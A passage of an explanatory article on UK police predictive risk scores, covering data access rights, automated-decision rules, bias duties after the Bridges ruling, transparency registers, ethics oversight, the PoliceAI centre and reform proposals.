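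The same procedure stopped one project. Police forces must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on data protection law. Avon and Somerset's officer refused to sign the draft assessment for a "Potential Offenders Dashboard" because of concerns about how it would use people's data, and the force never built it. But a data protection officer can only object to a project that somebody submits, and the Early Intervention App went into use without a completed assessment.

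### John Pegram's requests

John Pegram leads Bristol Copwatch, a group that monitors the police. At an anti-fascist protest in 2017, he struck an officer in the face. The officer conceded it appeared to be an accident, but a court convicted Pegram of assault. By 2022, according to The Canary, he was planning to sue the force over its handling of his records on the Police National Computer. He first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023, and in early 2024 he asked the force how it was using his data.

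He relied on a right in *Law enforcement processing*, the part of the Data Protection Act that covers the police. Anyone can ask a force whether it holds data about them and, if it does, obtain a copy. The force must also state its purpose, who has received the data, how long it expects to keep them and whatever it knows about where they came from. The copy should include any risk score, but the right does not cover an explanation of how the force calculated the score or what officers did because of it.

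A force can refuse a request if that is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime. It must normally give its reasons in writing, unless doing so would defeat the purpose of refusing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 weakened the right slightly. Forces now have to make only a "reasonable and proportionate search", a limit Parliament backdated to January 2024, and can take longer over complex requests.

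Wilding and Burgess report that the force at first refused to tell Pegram anything. Some months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the app but would not elaborate. In 2025, a year or so after he first asked, it told him that he had a profile but no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. He still does not know what else the app holds about him or whether it affects how officers treat him.

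That answer was probably easy for the force to give. Someone with a score of 90 would be more likely to be refused. If the force always told people when they had no score, a refusal would reveal that a person had one, so a force that wanted to keep scores secret would have to refuse everybody.

In July 2025 Pegram's lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge, which Liberty supports. He wants the force to remove his details and scrap the programme. The force would not comment on the case, and no hearing or ruling had come to light by early December 2026.

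People can also ask a force to correct or delete the records it uses to calculate a score. Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) describes a case against Warwickshire Police. In December 2023 an eight-year-old boy with autism and ADHD allegedly stamped on a riding stable employee's foot and made threats. His mother said he was having an autistic meltdown. The force recorded the allegation and refused to delete it. In September 2026 the court held that the refusal misapplied the relevant guidance, breached the boy's right to a private life and discriminated against him because of his disability.

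No court can convict a child of eight, but West Midlands Police's proposed harm score dashboard would have included suspects under ten, so a record like this could have counted towards a score. The boy's family could challenge the record because they knew about it, but people with high scores seldom know that the score exists or which entry raised it.

### How much needs to stay secret?

Police justify secrecy by arguing that people who know how a system works can get around it. The government accepts this in its guidance on algorithmic transparency, giving the example of a fraudster who changes his behaviour to avoid setting off a warning. The strength of the argument depends on what the force wants to keep secret.

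The case for secrecy is strong for today's patrol map, since a burglar who saw which areas were marked could go elsewhere. It can also be strong for a named person's score. A man who learned that he was near the top of a list of domestic abusers might guess that his partner had reported him and retaliate against her.

The argument that people could use disclosed information to manipulate their scores is much weaker for the list of predictors. Avon and Somerset has published all 91 that it uses to score violence. Nearly the only way to lower a count of recent burglaries is to commit fewer or avoid being caught. Measures of someone's associates would be easier to manipulate, because he could stop meeting them where police might see him. Nobody can exploit a table showing how often a model is wrong, so the argument gives forces no reason to withhold one.

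If a force refuses someone access, that person can ask the ICO to check whether the refusal was lawful, or go to court. The ICO can look at the force's recorded reasons, but it would not check whether the score was right.

### Why a score that "supports" an officer falls outside the rules

New data protection rules on automated police decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the old rules, a force could not take a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, and even those can go ahead with the person's explicit consent. For any other significant automated decision based on personal data, the force must tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. It can skip these steps where they would,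 for example, hinder the prevention of crime, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

None of this applies unless the decision meets two tests in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. It must have an adverse legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant adverse effect, and there must have been "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

Suppose the software gives Mark, the invented burglar, a score of 36 and puts him third on a list. A sergeant reads his file and sends an officer to visit him every week. In law, the sergeant was meaningfully involved and made the decision herself, with the score as one of the things she considered. Mark therefore has no right under these rules to learn about the score or contest it, even if she would never have thought of him without the list. A weekly visit might not count as a significant effect either.

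The law is less clear if the sergeant approves 50 names in five minutes. In *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, written for the old rules, the ICO says that human intervention has to be more than "a token review". The reviewer must consider all the available data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The new law also makes forces consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which gives someone like Mark an argument that the review was not meaningful. No court is known to have applied the test to a police score. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining meaningful involvement, and these could favour either side.

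The ICO says that police rarely take adverse decisions by automated means alone. That is probably true of arrests and warnings, but less obviously true of people whom a list leaves out. If software ranked victims of domestic abuse and advisers rang only the top 100, the woman in 101st place would lose help because of the ranking, without anyone having decided anything about her. The rules on automated decisions seem meant for such cases, but a court might not regard leaving her off a list as a decision, and she would first have to find out that the list existed.

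Police chiefs regard the officer as the main safeguard. The NPCC promises in *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) that human judgement and decision-making will "remain central". Officers can catch some errors. In Marciniak's study, a chief inspector took a wrongly listed woman off the most-wanted list, which is quicker than any appeal. But officers are much less likely to notice a missing name or a mistake in the underlying records. The officer's involvement also removes the legal rights that Mark would have had if a computer had decided alone, so he depends entirely on her noticing the mistake.

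It may also have become harder to prove that a score influenced an officer. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), forces no longer have to log why staff looked up or disclosed someone's data. The Act also gave the ICO new powers, including one to make witnesses attend interviews, and requires forces to acknowledge complaints about data within 30 days.

### The duty to look for bias

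The most useful court ruling for people with a police risk score is about live facial recognition, which South Wales Police used in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. Ed Bridges, who lives in the city, took the force to court. One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies could discriminate.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had broken this duty. South Wales Police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not release the details needed to test it. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that the force could not pass its duty to a supplier.

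The judges did not decide whether the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as an answer to whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. This question matters for risk scores because a suspect has no means of testing a model.

*PSED* (Goudie, 2020) notes that the judges described the duty as one about process, not outcome, and valued it because good processes tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies accountable. A force could therefore test a model, find that it wrongly flags more people in one ethnic group, give careful reasons for keeping it and still comply with the duty, though it might face a separate discrimination claim.

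Avon and Somerset has done more to check for bias than South Wales Police had, since its "bias check app" compares the average scores of white people and people of colour. But two groups can have the same average score even if the errors differ between them, and the force has said that it holds no counts that would show this. The force builds its own models, so it cannot blame a supplier for withholding information. It is unclear whether comparing averages would satisfy a court.

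In a more recent facial recognition case, *Thomson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the claimants argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the cameras. The claimants lost, and the court stressed that it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. *The Data Brief*, a bulletin from 5 Essex Chambers, whose members included one of the Met's barristers, notes that nobody fully developed a discrimination argument and that the claimants planned to appeal. A judge reviewing a risk score would probably also ask whether the force had clear rules and followed them, not whether a precision of 38% is good enough.

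### Freedom of information and the public register

Most of what outsiders know about Avon and Somerset's models comes from freedom of information requests. A public body must say whether it holds the requested information and supply it, normally within 20 working days, unless an exemption applies. People cannot use these requests to learn their own scores, because a reply counts as disclosure to the public and the force would withhold personal data.

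The force has not always complied. When someone asked about its "Reoffender" model, it disclosed some information, said it did not hold some of the rest, and left parts of the request unanswered. In July 2025 the ICO found that the force had breached its duty to answer and missed the time limit. It ordered the force to respond to the points the requester had raised when asking for an internal review. The ICO can make a force answer, but the answer may be that no record exists, as with Bristol's lost source code.

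Requests also work only for people who already know roughly what to ask for. A public register would solve that problem, and the government has one. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool they are piloting or using, with a short description for the general public and more detail for specialists. Most teams that have the information to hand need three to five hours to write a record.

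The standard covers any tool with a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, directly or indirectly. That includes scores that support an officer's decision, which the rules on automated decisions do not cover. But the standard is compulsory only for central government departments. The government encourages other public bodies, including police forces, to take part, and says it intends to extend the requirement over time. Bodies can leave out sensitive details, and the government prefers an incomplete record to none.

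Some forces have volunteered information. Hampshire and Thames Valley published an entry for their domestic abuse algorithm before either force was using it, which is earlier than the standard specifies. Outsiders can discuss how that tool defines high risk because of this entry.

### Guidance and the ethics group that never met

In its June 2025 guidance for forces, *Data-driven technologies*, the College of Policing asks senior leaders to keep the governance of a tool separate from operational decisions and to involve an ethics committee or similar body. Each tool should have named people who authorise its use, and each force might appoint someone to keep an internal list of its tools. For particularly high-risk projects, forces should publish the reasons for the tool, its risks and how they have reduced them, but only "where appropriate".

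The College of Policing also gives sensible technical advice in *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025). It warns of "data drift", in which the data change after developers build a model and its accuracy falls. This may be part of what happened to the West Midlands offender model. It also asks whether a force has enough staff to act on the extra assessments a tool will produce. Bristol's team for exploited children did not have enough. But forces can decide how closely to follow much of this advice, and the College states in *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) that this set of guidance does "not introduce new obligations".

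In March 2016 Avon and Somerset's ethics committee told the force to be careful about the data and variables it used, to ensure there was no bias, and to tell the public why and how it was making predictions. Records that Wilding and Burgess obtained suggest that the committee did not discuss the subject again after 2017. Pegram, who runs a local police monitoring group, first heard of the main app six years later.

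The force says on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviews "each product and project" in its data science work. A spokesperson told the journalists that the group had never met, because the force had produced no model "for which potential ethical issues have been identified". Somebody at the force must therefore have decided that each model raised no ethical issues before the group could discuss it.

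That judgement is hard to defend. A police data scientist led the work on Bristol's exploitation models, and in 2021 government officials reported "ethical tensions" in that project. The force's own data protection officer had concerns about the Potential Offenders Dashboard, but the force never built it, so the spokesperson's statement may be literally true. The West Midlands ethics committee, by contrast, was able to question a model and advised the force to reject it.

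Other areas are still setting up such bodies. Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reported in November that independent experts would examine police use of AI in the county. The panel's effectiveness will depend largely on whether it sees every tool or only those the force chooses to show it.

### PoliceAI as tester and promoter

The government launched PoliceAI (earlier written Police.AI) on 10 June 2026. The national centre has £75 million over three years to find, test and spread AI tools among all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The January figure was £115 million, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). The centre has about 50 staff, and the College of Policing hosts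 it until it moves into a planned national police service.

A single national tester could do a lot of good, because few forces have people who can spot a leak in a model's training data, and one failed test could stop dozens of forces from buying the same tool. But PoliceAI also has to get tools into use. Ministers have promised that it will free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, and Andy Marsh, who runs the College, has said that effective AI should be "injected like heroin" to speed up police work. As chief constable of Avon and Somerset in 2019, he announced that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within a year. Such promises will make it awkward for PoliceAI to report that a popular tool doesn't work.

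The government says AI models will have independent tests for accuracy and bias, building on those for facial recognition. Risk scores are harder to test than face matches, which testers can check the same day because they know who is in the photograph. To check a two-year forecast of violence, they must wait two years or use old records, where a mistake over dates can make a poor model look excellent. PoliceAI's early projects are mostly about case files, CCTV and other digital evidence, so it may be some time before anyone knows how well it handles forecasts.

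PoliceAI also promised a public register of the AI tools that police use, with a first version by autumn 2026. In August, Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* described the register as still to come, and in early December it was unclear whether it had been published. Researchers from the Probable Futures project had meanwhile mapped more than 70 tools. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that the study's 26 recommendations included compulsory transparency and independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition. A register that lists only "AI" could omit harm scores calculated with simple sums, like the one used for London's gangs list.

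RUSI's *Police.AI* points out a conflict between two government aims. Ministers want officers to spend less time on paperwork, but predictive tools depend on the records officers write. If cutting paperwork leaves those records incomplete, models will learn the wrong patterns.

### The 1,000 most dangerous men

In January 2026 Marsh proposed using predictive tools to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls in England and Wales. He argued that such men often move from one victim to another and are difficult to prosecute successfully, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. It is unclear how far the plan has progressed.

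The list averages 23 men per force, so detectives could read every file before acting. Short lists also tend to be more precise than long ones, but this one would leave out most dangerous men, just as the short list in the Greater Manchester study missed most of the later violence. The public might reasonably want police to act on the list anyway.

If convictions are hard to obtain, the scores would have to draw partly on allegations that no court has tested. Some men would be on the list because of mistaken identity or a wrongly merged record. The consequences for them could be severe, and a force could refuse to tell them on the ground that doing so would prejudice the prevention of crime. Refusing would often be right for the other men on the list, because warning them could endanger women. An outside reviewer who could see the files without telling the men might be the only workable check.

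A national list would need data from every force. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported in July that forces were planning a huge increase in the data they share. Police and Palantir, an American data analytics company, are also developing tools that will let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone contents and handle sensitive data. The Met has piloted Palantir's software in London, and Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the pilot's impact assessment concerning surveillance, transparency and staff consultation.

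Sharing data between forces would fix some errors, since a man who assaults women in three force areas may now look like a first offender in each. But it would also spread mistakes. If a person persuades one force to delete a false allegation, another force's score for them may still include it, just as old copies of the gangs list still carried names the Met had removed.

### Proposals in Parliament

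Parliament has paid more attention to facial recognition than to risk scores. In June 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to ban predictive policing. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which is not known to contain such a ban. In a Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a peer proposed barring live facial recognition at protests where police had imposed conditions, until Parliament approved a code of practice. The government has also consulted on a new legal framework, but it concerns biometrics and facial recognition, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*.

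In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for general rules on all police AI, with compulsory independent testing before a force uses a system, a regulator to enforce the rules, and a right for anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to learn of it and challenge it. That right would close the gap in the rules on automated decisions, because it would cover a score that an officer merely consulted. It would need an exception where telling a suspect would endanger a victim.

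Mark Rowley, who heads the Met, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, written for Liberty, agrees that waiting for a new law each time would be impractical, and concludes that Parliament should pass one flexible law covering all such technologies and give PoliceAI the power to regulate. All the police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 promising transparent and accountable use of AI, and Cardoso argues that they have not kept to it. Cardoso also suggests that the government could refuse to fund a new tool unless the force can show that it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.
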